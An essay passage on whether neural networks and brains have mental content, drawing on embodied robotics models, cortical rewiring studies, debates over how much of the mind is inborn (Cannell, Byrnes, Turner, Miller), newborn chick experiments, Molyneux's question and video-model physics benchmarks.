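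They probably underestimate CLIP. Photographs of dogs differ in countless ways, and so do captions that mention dogs. A network could match the photographs to the captions far more efficiently by using one state for dogs than by memorising the pairs. If their argument from efficiency works for text about floods, it should work at least as well for photographs of dogs, because dogs play a direct part in causing those photographs.

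Other models connect an already trained language model to a vision network and train only the connection, so the language model's parameters don't change. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the language model's states keep whatever content they already had, and that the connection adds only sensorimotor grounding.

### When a language model gets a body

Connecting a language model to a robot body may add nothing to the model's concepts. In SayCan, a Google project from 2022, a language model breaks a request for an apple into steps, such as finding an apple and picking it up, and separate software moves the robot. When the robot drops the apple, nothing in the language model changes. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore argue that the model has the same content it had before engineers connected it to the robot.

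Millikan's theory also supports this answer. The robot acts on the model's output, so it looks like a consumer, but no process has fitted the two to each other. Without such a process, the robot is using the model's states the way a forester uses tree rings.

The case is different if a system is trained on the results of its own actions. In a 2020 experiment by Hill and colleagues, a simulated agent explored a virtual room. When it looked at an unfamiliar object, it received the object's name, for example "dax". The researchers then moved everything around, told the agent to pick up the dax, and rewarded it if it did. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent's state for "dax" was about that object, although the agent and the object existed only in the simulation.

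RT-2 and OpenVLA apply the same idea to physical robots. Engineers took models that had already learned from text and pictures and trained them further to turn camera images and instructions into movements. Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series are more recent examples. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe these models' training data as combining images, language, records of movements, task descriptions and proprioceptive states (measurements of the robot's own position). They argue that some of the models' internal states persist because those states help the robot act successfully.

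That depends on how the training measures success. If a model learns to reproduce recorded movements, its error is how far it departs from the recording. A demonstrator who fumbles with a cup would then teach the model to fumble, just as a writer who puts "Kraków" for "Warsaw" teaches a language model the wrong capital. If the training instead rewards the robot when the cup ends up on the shelf, the cup's position determines which movements are reinforced. The contrast isn't absolute, because engineers can use both methods and usually record demonstrations that worked. But we can't tell which kind of training a model has had just from knowing that it has cameras and joints.

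Suppose a language model uses a certain internal state to process the word "heavy". Engineers put the model in a robot and train it on its own attempts to lift things, and the same state comes to control how firmly the gripper closes. Coelho Mollo and Millière would say the state was already about weight, provided the model had already been suitably fine-tuned. If so, the robot training gave the state a new use. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* implies instead that the state was only about the word, in which case the training gave it new content.

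Either way, the training makes a practical difference. The language model on Cojocariu's Mars could adapt only through what the settlers wrote, but a robot that lifted crates there could learn by handling them.

Researchers could look for the change by comparing the model's states before and after the robot training. If raising the activity of the "heavy" state makes the robot grip harder even when nobody has used the word, the state affects more than the model's use of language. It would still be hard to tell whether the state represented weight or something closer to "needs a firm grip", which would also apply to a wet bar of soap.

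A person who becomes almost completely paralysed can still think about football. So even if movement is needed to acquire some concepts, it isn't needed to keep them. This fits theories that base content on history, and it counts against the view that a system must be able to act now to think about anything.

### Which contents need a body, and what kind

Language seems to be enough for a great deal of general knowledge. Someone with no relevant sensory experience can learn from other people that stoats are brown, that uranium is radioactive and that coconuts grow on palms, because others have had the contact with these things that she lacks. If testimony works for her, there is no obvious reason it should fail for a model just because the subject is visible.

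A thought about a particular object that is present, such as "that cup is about to fall", needs something to connect it to that cup and not to another just like it. No encyclopaedia mentions the cup, so a text-only model can pick it out only through a user's description. If the user moves to another room and keeps typing about "that cup", the text may not show that the user now means a different cup. A robot with a camera can track the cup by sight.

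The ability to recognise and handle things also seems to need more than text. People can read about how to hold an egg, but the right pressure depends on the hand and on what the fingers feel. Here too the body affects what a concept includes. A robot with a two-fingered gripper might sort objects by whether they have two parallel sides it can squeeze. That would be a good category for the robot, though no human language has a word for it. Coelho Mollo and Millière's suggestion that machines may have "alien" contents is easier to believe for such a robot than for a model trained only on human writing.

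None of these examples requires the body to have evolved. A cochlear implant converts sound into electrical signals and passes them to the auditory nerve, and people who use one can hear that someone is at the door. Their thoughts are about the person knocking even though the microphone was made in a factory. The nerve and the brain did evolve, but an objection based on them is no longer about the senses. If evolution supplies something essential there, it would have to be something that a camera and a robot arm leave out, such as the system having its own needs or an inborn readiness to interpret sensory input. Molyneux's question, whether someone born blind who gained sight would recognise by eye the shapes she knew by touch, is partly about that readiness.

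Conscious experience may be an exception. The woman who has never seen brown doesn't know what it looks like, and perhaps a robot with an excellent camera doesn't either. If that knowledge requires conscious experience, giving a machine better sensors won't settle whether it can know what brown looks like. But the woman can think about brown stoats without that knowledge, so lacking it can't be what stops a machine from thinking about them.

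## The case that minds learn almost everything

The answer to Molyneux's question depends partly on how much of seeing the brain has to learn. John Locke, who discussed the question in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, thought that all our ideas come from experience. His modern successors, mostly in neuroscience and machine learning, accept that evolution built the brain but think it supplied mainly an ability to learn and some things to want. If they are right, most human thoughts get their content from a process rather like the training of a neural network, which makes it harder to argue that networks lack content because they did not evolve.

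### The same cortex everywhere

Different regions of the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, handle vision, hearing, movement and planning. Yet they look much alike under a microscope, with about six layers of cells connected in similar ways. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all the regions carry out the same basic operation, and that a region becomes visual or auditory because of what connects to it.

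But each region of the cortex does the same job in nearly everyone, which suggests that it evolved for that job. Mountcastle's idea allows another explanation. Fibres carrying signals from the eyes reach the same part of the cortex in everyone, so that part learns to see. One way to decide between these explanations is to send the eyes' signals to a different part of the cortex.

### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

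Surgeons have redirected signals from the eye to the auditory cortex in newborn hamsters and ferrets, whose brains are still forming connections. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the method, which Frost developed in hamsters and Mriganka Sur in ferrets. They damaged the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that normally receives fibres from the eye, and cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the thalamus, which relays them to the cortex. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory part of the thalamus, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex.

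In 2000 Sharma and colleagues reported that the rewired auditory cortex had developed cells tuned to edges at particular angles, as visual cortex does. The same year, von Melchner and colleagues tested whether rewired ferrets could use the visual signals reaching this cortex. They trained the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds, and destroyed the normal visual relay to make them depend mainly on the new pathway. The ferrets still gave the response for lights when shown a light, but lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex as well.

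In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer admire this experiment but think it shows less than people suppose. A ferret can notice a light without being able to tell a vertical line from a horizontal one, so the test doesn't show that the animals used the cells tuned to angles. Auditory cortex also already detects signals. Makin and Krakauer conclude that the region applied a general operation to a new input, without acquiring a new kind of representation. They add that the original researchers suggested the two regions might process signals in similar ways.

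This conclusion fits Mountcastle's proposal quite well, since he thought the regions already shared an operation. But it counts against the bolder claim that visual experience can turn auditory cortex into a full replacement for visual cortex.

The rewired ferrets are also evidence that the evolutionary history of a brain region doesn't determine content by itself. Auditory cortex evolved to process sound, so if content depended only on that history, the ferrets would have mistaken every light for a sound. Their behaviour suggests that they saw the lights. Millikan can accept this, because she holds that learning, as well as evolution, can supply functions.

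### A universal learner and its inborn parts

Jacob Cannell built a theory of the whole brain on results like these in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). His opponents are evolutionary psychologists like Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who describe the mind as many programs that evolved for particular tasks, such as recognising faces, finding food or choosing a mate.

Cannell defines a universal learning machine by what it has before any experience:

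- a prior, meaning an initial preference for some internal programs over others;
- an initial utility function, which determines what counts as doing well;
- a general learning algorithm.

The machine receives observations, acts, and keeps revising its internal programs to better satisfy its utility function. In people, Cannell says, "nothing is innate except for the learning and reward machinery itself", along with a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits. An infant, for example, has taste detectors and a crude set of likes and dislikes. Feedback from digestion and mood refines these, and the adult may come to enjoy coffee and beer.

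Despite these substantial exceptions, Cannell estimates that 99.999 per cent of the information in an adult mind comes from culture. He gives no calculation for the figure, and the amount of information is a poor guide to its importance. A database of ten million chess games contains far more information than the rules of chess, but every game depends on those rules.

Cannell also cites the example of blind people who navigate by listening to the echoes of their own clicks. Thaler and colleagues found in 2011 that such people process the echoes largely in what would normally be visual cortex. No one could have inherited a circuit for echolocation there, so the brain must have learned to use that region in a new way.

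One of the essay's first critics argued that a general learner might be only an inefficient fallback for when specialised regions fail. He pointed out that damage to particular regions causes particular disabilities, such as face blindness, from which people often don't fully recover. Cannell replied, correctly, that damage would have the same effect if the region had learned its job, so the disabilities don't show whether the specialisation is innate or learned. The rewired ferrets don't rule out a fallback either, because the surgeons had cut off the auditory cortex's usual input.

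"Universal" also has to be read loosely. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) cites a theorem that no learning algorithm does well on every possible kind of data. Cannell accepts that practical learners need good priors, but he thinks the success of neural networks shows that a small prior is enough.

### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, locates the inborn parts more specifically in the brain. In *Two subsystems*, a post in his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he estimates that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. This "Learning Subsystem" includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, and its outputs are useless to the animal at first. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the "Steering Subsystem". It contains detailed instructions from the genome, such as which muscles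 to contract to vomit, and it sends rewards and other training signals to the parts that learn. As a deliberately simplified example, Byrnes suggests that a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a person's rewards gaining status. With such different rewards, similar learning methods would produce very different animals.

Learning "from scratch" can still start with inborn structure. In a comment on *The heritability of human values*, an essay by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, Byrnes says that the large-scale wiring of the cortex is mostly or entirely inborn, and that it makes each part of the cortex more likely to learn certain kinds of pattern. He compares this to an untrained image network, in which engineers have decided how the layers connect but the weights are still random.

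Byrnes thinks each subsystem needs its own way of processing the senses. When a mouse sees an expanding dark blob overhead, a bird of prey is often about to seize it, and a mouse that had to learn this by experience might be killed the first time. The genome can connect a simple blob detector in the midbrain to a circuit for running away. It can't use the visual cortex this way, because even if the cortex learns to recognise such blobs, the neurons that will do so aren't fixed in advance.

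Under Byrnes's division, therefore, a newborn animal's mind still has content. On Millikan's theory, the mouse's detector represents danger before the mouse has learned anything, just as the young bat's response to a smooth plate is about water. According to Byrnes, the Steering Subsystem lacks access to learned concepts such as debt, popularity or soy sauce.

Evolution could still influence which concepts the cortex acquires. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* welcomes Byrnes's account. Its author had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific cost functions, or measures of success and failure, that train different parts of the cortex to learn what the animal needs. On that proposal, two animals could start life with equally blank cortexes and reliably learn different things.

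### Concepts the genome cannot find

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner extends the point about blob detectors to human values in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He begins with an engineering problem. Someone who wants an AI system to value trees can't simply connect a reward to its concept of a tree, because nobody knows before training where in the network that concept will form. He thinks the genome faces the same problem with people:

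1. People learn the concept of death, and it forms in neurons whose location isn't predictable.
2. To connect a circuit directly to a concept, the genome would need a predictable location.
3. So the genome can't directly build a circuit that fires whenever someone thinks about death.
4. So it can't make people fear death by means of such a circuit.

Turner draws the same conclusion about thoughts of cheating on a partner, seeking power or wasting money already spent. Signals from the senses are different, because the cells that carry them are in predictable places. For instance, the genome could connect cells in the retina to a cute-face detector that triggers a reward.

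Turner argues against the idea that learning always puts a concept in roughly the same place relative to other concepts, which would let the genome specify where to find it. The brains of people blind from birth are organised very differently. If people cared about one another because of a circuit connected to the usual location of the concept of a person, that circuit would not find the concept in blind people, yet they care about others too. This is a good argument against fixed locations, though Turner admits that evolution might have found some other method. He put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at under 4 per cent, raised it to 8 per cent after a conversation with another researcher, and later lowered it to 3 per cent.

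Other methods may be more common than these estimates suggest. One reply to Turner's essay points out that animals had systems for regulating hunger and temperature long before they had a cortex. The genome can make hunger unpleasant through these systems, and the cortex then learns what relieves it. No inborn circuit has to locate the learned concept of bread, because eating bread changes the state of the body.

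Another reply appeals to imprinting. A gosling inherits a tendency to follow the first large moving thing it meets. This is usually its mother, so the gosling soon learns to recognise her, and its attachment passes from the crude cue to the learned concept. Imprinting can go wrong, as it did for the goslings that followed the zoologist Konrad Lorenz, but it shows how the genome can attach a feeling to a learned concept without specifying where in the brain the concept will form. Turner's argument therefore excludes one mechanism but leaves a good deal of room for inborn influence on what people come to want.

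### What heritable values show

Turner and Quintin Pope made this argument part of "shard theory", which holds that human values develop from simple inborn rewards. Miller objects in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that this is too close to a blank-slate view. Heritability is the share of the differences among people in a population that is due to genetic differences, and researchers often estimate it from twins. Fraternal twins share about half as much of their genetic variation as identical twins do, so if scores on a political questionnaire correlate at 0.60 in identical twins and 0.35 in fraternal twins, the simplest estimate of heritability is 2 × (0.60 − 0.35) = 0.50.

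Miller cites a 2015 review of 2,748 papers covering more than 14 million pairs of twins. Across 17,804 traits, average heritability was 0.49, and growing up in the same family usually made little difference. Political, religious and moral values are also moderately heritable. Miller argues that if genes only set up a few rewards and experience did the rest, heritability should fall as people get older. Instead it often rises. For intelligence, it goes from about 20 per cent in infancy to 80 per cent in adulthood, according to one review.

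Byrnes argues that genetic differences can matter more with age because people go on learning. He imagines a girl whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas attractive to her, but who has never heard any, so she can't be an authoritarian child. As an adult she meets more people and reads more widely, so she is more likely to come across the ideas that suit her.

A high heritability also doesn't show that a concept is inborn. Miller mentions that voting behaviour is heritable, but nobody is born with the concept of an election. A low heritability doesn't show that a trait is learned, either. Accidents and illness cause nearly all differences in the number of legs people have, so the heritability of leg number is close to zero, even though genes build legs. Miller himself says that behaviour genetics explains differences among people, not how a trait develops.

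He has another objection, which does concern mechanisms. If the genome can't specify mature values because it can't "scan" a finished brain, he says, then it couldn't specify a heart or a spine either. Shard theory's proponents answer that they only meant that there are limits on how an inborn circuit can connect with what a brain has learned. That seems right, because the heart forms in the same place in almost everyone, whatever they go on to experience, while the neurons for a concept depend on what the person learns. The proponents add that they would have guessed a heritability of about 50 per cent for values themselves.

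Miller has good evidence that genes influence what people value, including tastes that appear only at puberty or in adulthood. That evidence shows much less about where people get the concepts they use to think about those things.

### Six billion bits

Some people hope to show by arithmetic that the brain must learn nearly everything. Human DNA contains about 3.1 billion base pairs, each of which takes 2 bits to record because there are four possibilities:

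3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 ≈ 6 × 10⁹ bits

An adult brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. A complete wiring list would have to name the target of each one. Picking out one neuron among some 80 billion takes about 36 bits, since 2³⁶ is about 69 billion:

10¹⁴ × 36 = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits

A list of every connection in the human brain would be about 600,000 times longer than the genome, even if the list left out the strength of each connection and the genome encoded nothing else. Small brains don't have this problem. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) makes the comparison with the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. A table with one bit for every possible connection needs 302², or about 91,000 bits, and the worm's genome could hold about 2,000 copies of it.

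So the human genome can't contain a wiring list, but that doesn't show that most of the brain's structure comes from learning. When someone drew that conclusion in the discussion of Miller's essay, a reply pointed out that a short program can produce a much longer output. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" determines about 4 million connections in a grid of a million neurons, and about 4 billion in a grid of a billion. The genome's size limits how complicated the inborn structure can be, but not how large.

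The arithmetic does not rule out inborn knowledge either. If only a hundredth of the genome went towards it, that would be 60 million bits, enough to store several long novels as plain text. But counting bits of DNA is crude. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) warns that the genome is neither a blueprint nor an algorithm, so the comparison with text does not mean that it contains a list of facts about snakes and faces.

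The genome can also leave out anything that the world reliably supplies. Cosmides and Tooby argued that it needn't specify everything about space, time and causes, because every child will encounter objects that obey the same physics. Miller dislikes calling the result "learned", since the brain evolved to rely on those regularities. In such cases, the dispute between nature and nurture is partly about which word to use. A child's expectation that a cup will fall depends on experience of falling things and on a brain that evolved in a world where things fall.

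### Squeezing a network through a genome

Simple wiring rules produce grids and repeated modules, but a spider's ability to build a web seems to need something more specific. Zador argues that most animal behaviour is inborn like this. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and deer mice dig burrows like their biological parents' even when foster mothers of another species raise them. Animals that have to learn everything may die before they finish. If two species perform equally well as adults, but one performs at 98 per cent of that level at birth and the other at 50, the first should usually outcompete the second.

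Zador also thinks that inborn and learned abilities work together. When a young rat first explores outside the nest, cells in its hippocampus start to fire at particular places, so the tendency to make maps is inborn. But which cell fires at which place depends on the rat's surroundings. Zador calls the need to compress all such inborn wiring into the genome the "genomic bottleneck".

Shuvaev and colleagues, who include Zador, tested whether a small "genome" could specify a network that already works. Their large network had about 600,000 parameters and sorted images of handwritten digits. A second network, with about 2,000 parameters, played the part of the genome. It received binary labels for two neurons in the large network and gave the strength of the connection between them. The procedure went as follows:

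1. Train the large network briefly on digits.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's weights.
3. Use the small network's approximate weights as a new starting point for the large one.
4. Repeat until the large network performs well as soon as the small one has generated it.

With random weights, the large network classifies about 10 per cent of digits correctly, and ordinary training raises this to about 98. With weights generated by the small network, its "genome", it scored 94 per cent before any further training, although the genome was 322 times smaller than the large network. At 1,038-fold compression, it still scored 79 per cent. Shuffling the generated weights reduced performance to chance, so the scores depended on which neurons the small network had connected.

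A harder test used colour photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as cats and aeroplanes. With 92-fold compression, a nine-layer network began at 76 per cent accuracy, compared with 89 per cent after full training.

The inborn ability was fairly narrow. Networks that started from the compressed digit network learned to sort pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than networks that started from random weights. The first two layers of the compressed photograph network did help with learning to read house numbers, and they helped more than direct copies of the original layers. But compression gave networks a head start on the task the genome had prepared them for, and didn't make them learn faster in general.

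These experiments show that a compact set of rules can specify a particular skill, but not that the same method could bridge a gap of 600,000 to 1. Sorting digits doesn't need 600,000 parameters, so a network of that size can be compressed a lot. Shuvaev and colleagues also adjusted both networks by gradient descent, and they say they didn't intend a realistic model of evolution or development.

### Learned content and inborn drives

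The digit network had an ability before any training of its own, so inborn structure isn't unique to living things. Its small "genome" had also been adjusted according to what worked. On a theory that lets training supply functions, the large network could have states about digits the first time it is used.

People learn most of their concepts. Nobody inherits a mental state about soy sauce or debt. If such states have content, and the brain acquires them by adjusting connections in a cortex that began without them, then a trained network's states can't lack content just because they were learned rather than inherited. Millikan's defenders can still reply that the learning mechanism itself has an evolved function, but that helps them only if nothing except evolution could supply such a function.

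This argument depends on its claim that humans learn their concepts. That claim is plausible for soy sauce but less certain for objects, numbers and faces, where experiments with newborns provide direct evidence. The argument also covers only the part of the brain that learns in Byrnes's account. A language model has something roughly like the cortex, but nothing like a hypothalamus that makes hunger unpleasant.

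Drives can affect which contents a learner acquires. Byrnes suggests that a system with curiosity but no inborn interest in people might spend its time finding ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. Human infants avoid this partly because the brainstem directs their attention to faces and speech. Engineers solve the problem for a language model by choosing its training text, so it learns a great deal about people without needing an inborn interest in them.

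A missing drive may not take away content that a learner already has. Byrnes describes high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of the usual social instincts but still understand the world, themselves and language. A man who has never felt guilt can understand it well enough to exploit it in others. Similarly, a machine without hunger or affection might have states about food and friendship but use them very differently than people do.

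## What newborns know before learning, and whether networks can learn it

Newborns offer the most direct test of how much a mind has to learn, because they have had little time to learn. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others think newborns start with a good deal of knowledge. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) describes this "core knowledge" hypothesis, which holds that humans have evolutionarily ancient systems, inborn or early to develop, that represent basic features of the world such as objects, space, number and agents. An infant with such a system could expect a ball that rolls behind a sofa to still exist, even if she had never watched a ball before.

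The philosophers Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis defend a broad version of this view in *The Building Blocks of Thought* (2024). They say the dispute is about what psychological equipment learning starts from. Both sides accept that there must be some, but nativists think it includes many parts specialised for particular subjects, while empiricists think it consists mostly of a few general-purpose ones. Both views are therefore compatible with evidence that infants learn a great deal and that they have an inborn way of learning.

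### What exactly is inborn?

A chick that follows its mother might have hatched with an internal state already about hens. It might instead have hatched with a bias in attention, such as a tendency to approach anything that moves like an animal, and then learned about hens from the one it approached. Or it might have hatched with only a learning rule, such as growing attached to whatever it sees most in its first days. In an ordinary farmyard, the chick would end up following the hen in all three cases.

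Experiments can partly tell these explanations apart. If a chick prefers one thing to another the first time it sees anything, a rule for learning from visual experience can't explain the preference. Experimenters can then vary what the chick sees to test how specific the preference is, since a chick with a mental state about hens ought to distinguish a hen from a cat.

Expectations that appear later are harder to trace. One method would be to raise animals in a world with different regularities. Suppose every object a chick has seen go behind a screen has vanished for good. A chick that relies on a general learning rule should come to expect this, while one that hatched expecting objects to last should keep looking for them, at least for a while.

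### Chicks that hatched in the dark

Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato hatched 765 chicks in total darkness for *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* (2005). Each chick spent half an hour on a treadmill in the dark, because earlier work had shown that exercise is crucial for inborn preferences like this one to develop. So an inborn preference can depend on experience, though not on experience of the thing preferred. The researchers then put each chick in a runway with a screen at either end and recorded where it spent the next six minutes.

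The screens showed 13 moving points of light. In one display, the points followed the joints of a walking hen. Chicks preferred this display to one in which the points turned together like a rigid object, and to one in which they moved at random. But they didn't prefer the hen to a walking cat, which is a predator of chicks, or to a scrambled hen, in which each point kept its motion but started a centimetre from its proper place.

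Vallortigara and colleagues suggest that chicks have two systems, much as in the imprinting of goslings. An inborn system directs the chick towards things that move like vertebrates, and a second system then learns the details of whichever animal the chick finds, usually its mother.

Other findings fit this explanation. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* describes naive chicks that approached the stuffed heads of a duck and a polecat as well as those of hens, and macaques that had never seen a face but looked equally at human and monkey ones. Some inborn preferences are more elaborate. *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion* (Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues, 2024) reports that naive female chicks preferred two point-light hens facing each other to two back to back, while males had no preference. But researchers can't assume that a preference exists just because it would be useful.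 *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation* reports that the expected preference for a shape that keeps its front facing forward didn't appear, and that females preferred the other shape.

Whether the chicks in the dark had inborn content as well as an inborn bias depends on the theory of content. If natural selection favoured the preference because it led chicks to their mothers, Millikan could say that the chick's state represents its mother, and that a chick walking towards the cat is making a mistake. Neander could say that the state represents a certain kind of motion, and that the same chick is right. On either theory the chick hatches with a state about something, but this is much less than core knowledge, which is supposed to let an infant reason about objects.

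### Recognising by sight what one has only touched

Molyneux, Locke and George Berkeley all thought that someone born blind who gained sight would not at first recognise a cube or a sphere by looking. *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* quotes Berkeley's view that sight would bring the person a "new set of ideas", with no perceptible connection to touch.

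*Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration* describes a test that Richard Held and colleagues published in 2011. The five children they tested, aged 8 to 17, had had little or no sight before treatment. Afterwards they could tell objects apart by looking, but at first they couldn't match what they saw with what they had felt.

That seems to support Locke, but years of blindness can damage the visual system, so the children may have failed because they saw the shapes poorly. Success wouldn't have settled the question either. *Investigating what felt shapes look like* cites Leibniz's objection that a newly sighted person might work out the answer by reasoning, for example by comparing how symmetrical the two shapes are. Held's test used Lego shapes, so a child who had felt a shape with many edges could have looked for the busiest part of the scene.

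Chicks avoid some of these problems, because a day or two in darkness doesn't harm their sight and nobody can describe the objects to them. Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024), in *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, hatched chicks in the dark in compartments with either two smooth wooden cubes or two cubes with metal bolts sticking out of their sides. After at least 24 hours, each chick, which had never seen anything, entered a lit arena with one cube of each kind behind a mesh.

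Chicks from the smooth compartments spent 61 per cent of their choosing time near the smooth cube, compared with 45 per cent for chicks from the bumpy ones. The difference was present in the first minute. Versace and colleagues conclude that the chick's brain can match touch with sight without having experienced the two together.

The result is good evidence for an inborn link, with some limits. Of the 103 chicks tested, 31 never approached either cube closely enough to count. The chicks that had lived with bumpy cubes spent 55 per cent of their time near the bumpy one, only about 1.3 standard errors from an even split, so the finding depends on the comparison between groups. Both objects were cubes, so the chicks matched bumpiness and did not have to tell a cube from a sphere. A version of Leibniz's objection might also apply, if chicks simply match more varied sensations in one sense with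 more detail in the other. The researchers made this less likely by putting a box with 12 visible bolts behind the smooth cube.

Human newborns have taken a similar test. *What do We Know about Neonatal Cognition?* describes how a baby holds an object until it becomes familiar, then sees that object and a new one in turn. Versace and colleagues accept that newborns have recognised objects this way, but note that those babies had already had some chance to see and touch things at the same time.

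Even a clear "yes" to Molyneux's question would not show that any concepts are inborn. Schwenkler (2015), in a commentary on *Multimodal Theories of Recognition and Their Relation to Molyneux's Question*, endorses the psychologist Altieri's point that a nativist about concepts should predict "yes" only if she also thinks that sight and touch share an inborn code, or that the brain automatically translates both into a common code. The chicks seem to have such a code for bumpiness, which gives them an advantage over CLIP, which had to learn how pictures go with captions. But a chick could have the code without any concept of a cube.

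### Brains with little or no experience

Brain organoids are small pieces of brain tissue grown from human stem cells, with no eyes, ears or body. *Functional neuronal circuitry and oscillatory dynamics in human brain organoids* reports that their neurons fire spontaneously, and that the timing suggests many weak connections around a much smaller set of strong ones. In 2025 a paper in *Nature Neuroscience* described firing sequences in organoids that had never received sensory input.

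So human tissue can organise its activity to some extent before anything in the world affects it, but this doesn't show that the sequences are about anything. Nothing in an organoid uses them to guide an action, and they don't seem to represent any one object or place more than another. In a whole brain, they might serve as ready-made patterns that experience later attaches to things, but then they would help the brain learn without being knowledge themselves.

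The evidence from infants is closer to what nativists need. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, scanned the brains of two-month-olds as they looked at pictures, and obtained usable data from 101. The pictures showed 12 kinds of thing, such as cats, trees and shopping carts, with three examples of each. In a region that adults use to recognise objects, pictures of the same kind produced similar patterns of activity, even after the researchers controlled for size, colour and two measures of shape. Activity in the region also distinguished animate from inanimate things, although its correlation with a perfect division was only 0.20 at two months, rising to 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults.

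However, two months is long enough to learn something, and O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether the categories were there at birth. They also found that the infants' brain patterns resembled those of a fully trained artificial network more than those of an untrained one. This suggests that a system could learn such categories from images, but it doesn't show that the infants learned them that way.

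Like probes of language models, the scans detect information without showing that anything uses it. Looking-time experiments had detected no sensitivity to the difference between animate and inanimate things before about ten months of age. Younger infants may use the information in ways those experiments miss. If they don't, their brains hold information about cats and trees for months before it guides what they do.

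### Networks that saw what a chick saw

If a general-purpose network can learn a supposedly inborn ability from a newborn's experience, that experience contains enough to learn it from. Justin Wood raised chicks in chambers where the only object was a virtual one on a screen, turning through 60 degrees. After a week, he showed each chick this object from a new angle on one wall and an unfamiliar object on the opposite wall. The chicks recognised their object from all 11 new viewpoints, even though turning one of the two objects can change the image more than swapping it for the other.

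Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine and moved a simulated chick around it. They recorded 80,000 images from the simulated chick's point of view and used them to train vision transformers, which apply the attention mechanism of language models to patches of an image. The images had no labels. The main learning rule made the network's representations of successive images more alike. For the image at time t, the error was

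−log [(exp(s(t, t+1)/τ) + exp(s(t, t+2)/τ)) ÷ Σ exp(s(t, k)/τ)]

where s(t, k) is the similarity between the representations of images t and k, the sum covers all the other images in the batch, and τ is 0.5. Suppose there are just four others, the next two frames and two unrelated images. If all four are equally similar to the image at t, the error is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If the similarity is 0.9 for the next two frames and 0.1 for the unrelated images, the error falls to about 0.18.

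To test the networks, the researchers used these representations to train a simple classifier to distinguish the two objects, then tried it on a viewpoint it had not seen. The networks did at least as well as the chicks. Untrained networks did worst, and performance improved with the number of images.

The classifier learned from labelled pictures of both objects from 11 of the 12 viewpoints, an advantage the chicks never had. But the networks still roughly matched the chicks when the classifier learned from a single viewpoint. The networks also didn't need an extravagant amount of data. Pandey and colleagues estimate that if an animal's brain learns from about ten images a second and the animal is awake half the time, it receives about 430,000 images in its first day. At that rate, the two-month-olds in the scanner had received about 26 million.

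Pandey and colleagues say that their networks had no hard-coded knowledge of objects or space. That is true of the starting weights, but the learning rule treats images a fraction of a second apart as belonging together. This works well in a world where things last, but would be useless if objects appeared and vanished at random. So part of what nativists attribute to inborn knowledge of objects may instead come from an inborn way of learning about them.

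The experiment shows what a chick could learn, but a chick might hatch with abilities that a network needs 80,000 images to acquire. The comparison also leaves out that a chick decides where to go and what to look at, whereas the networks received their images in an order fixed in advance.

### Learning physics from video

Psychologists often test infants' expectations about objects by showing them something impossible and measuring how long they look. In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that seemed to swing back through the space where a box was standing. The infants looked longer at this than at a screen that stopped when it reached the box, as if they expected the hidden box to still be there.

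Garrido and colleagues adapted the method for V-JEPA, a video model from Meta. During training, V-JEPA receives videos with parts hidden and predicts its own internal representation of the missing parts, not their exact pixels. To test it, the researchers gave it the start of a video and measured the distance between its prediction for the next frames and its representation of the actual frames, which they call "surprise". In each pair of videos, they counted the one with more surprise as the one the model classified as impossible.

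V-JEPA chose correctly in 98 per cent of pairs on the IntPhys test, where guessing gives 50. It scored 66 and 62 per cent on two other tests. A model that predicted pixels did little better than untrained networks, and so did language models that could process video. V-JEPA did well when objects vanished or changed shape. But a version the researchers examined in more detail showed no significant gain over untrained networks when solid objects passed through each other or collided.

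A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of instructional videos still scored over 70 per cent, though the training went through those hours about 2,000 times, the equivalent of 30 years of viewing. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can acquire intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge.

A harder test soon made that conclusion look premature. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) used realistic scenes, moving cameras, and objects that stay out of sight for longer. Its videos come in sets of four. For example, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in the way, and either goes straight or changes course. Each outcome is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a model can't succeed just by rating one kind of movement as unlikely.

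| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
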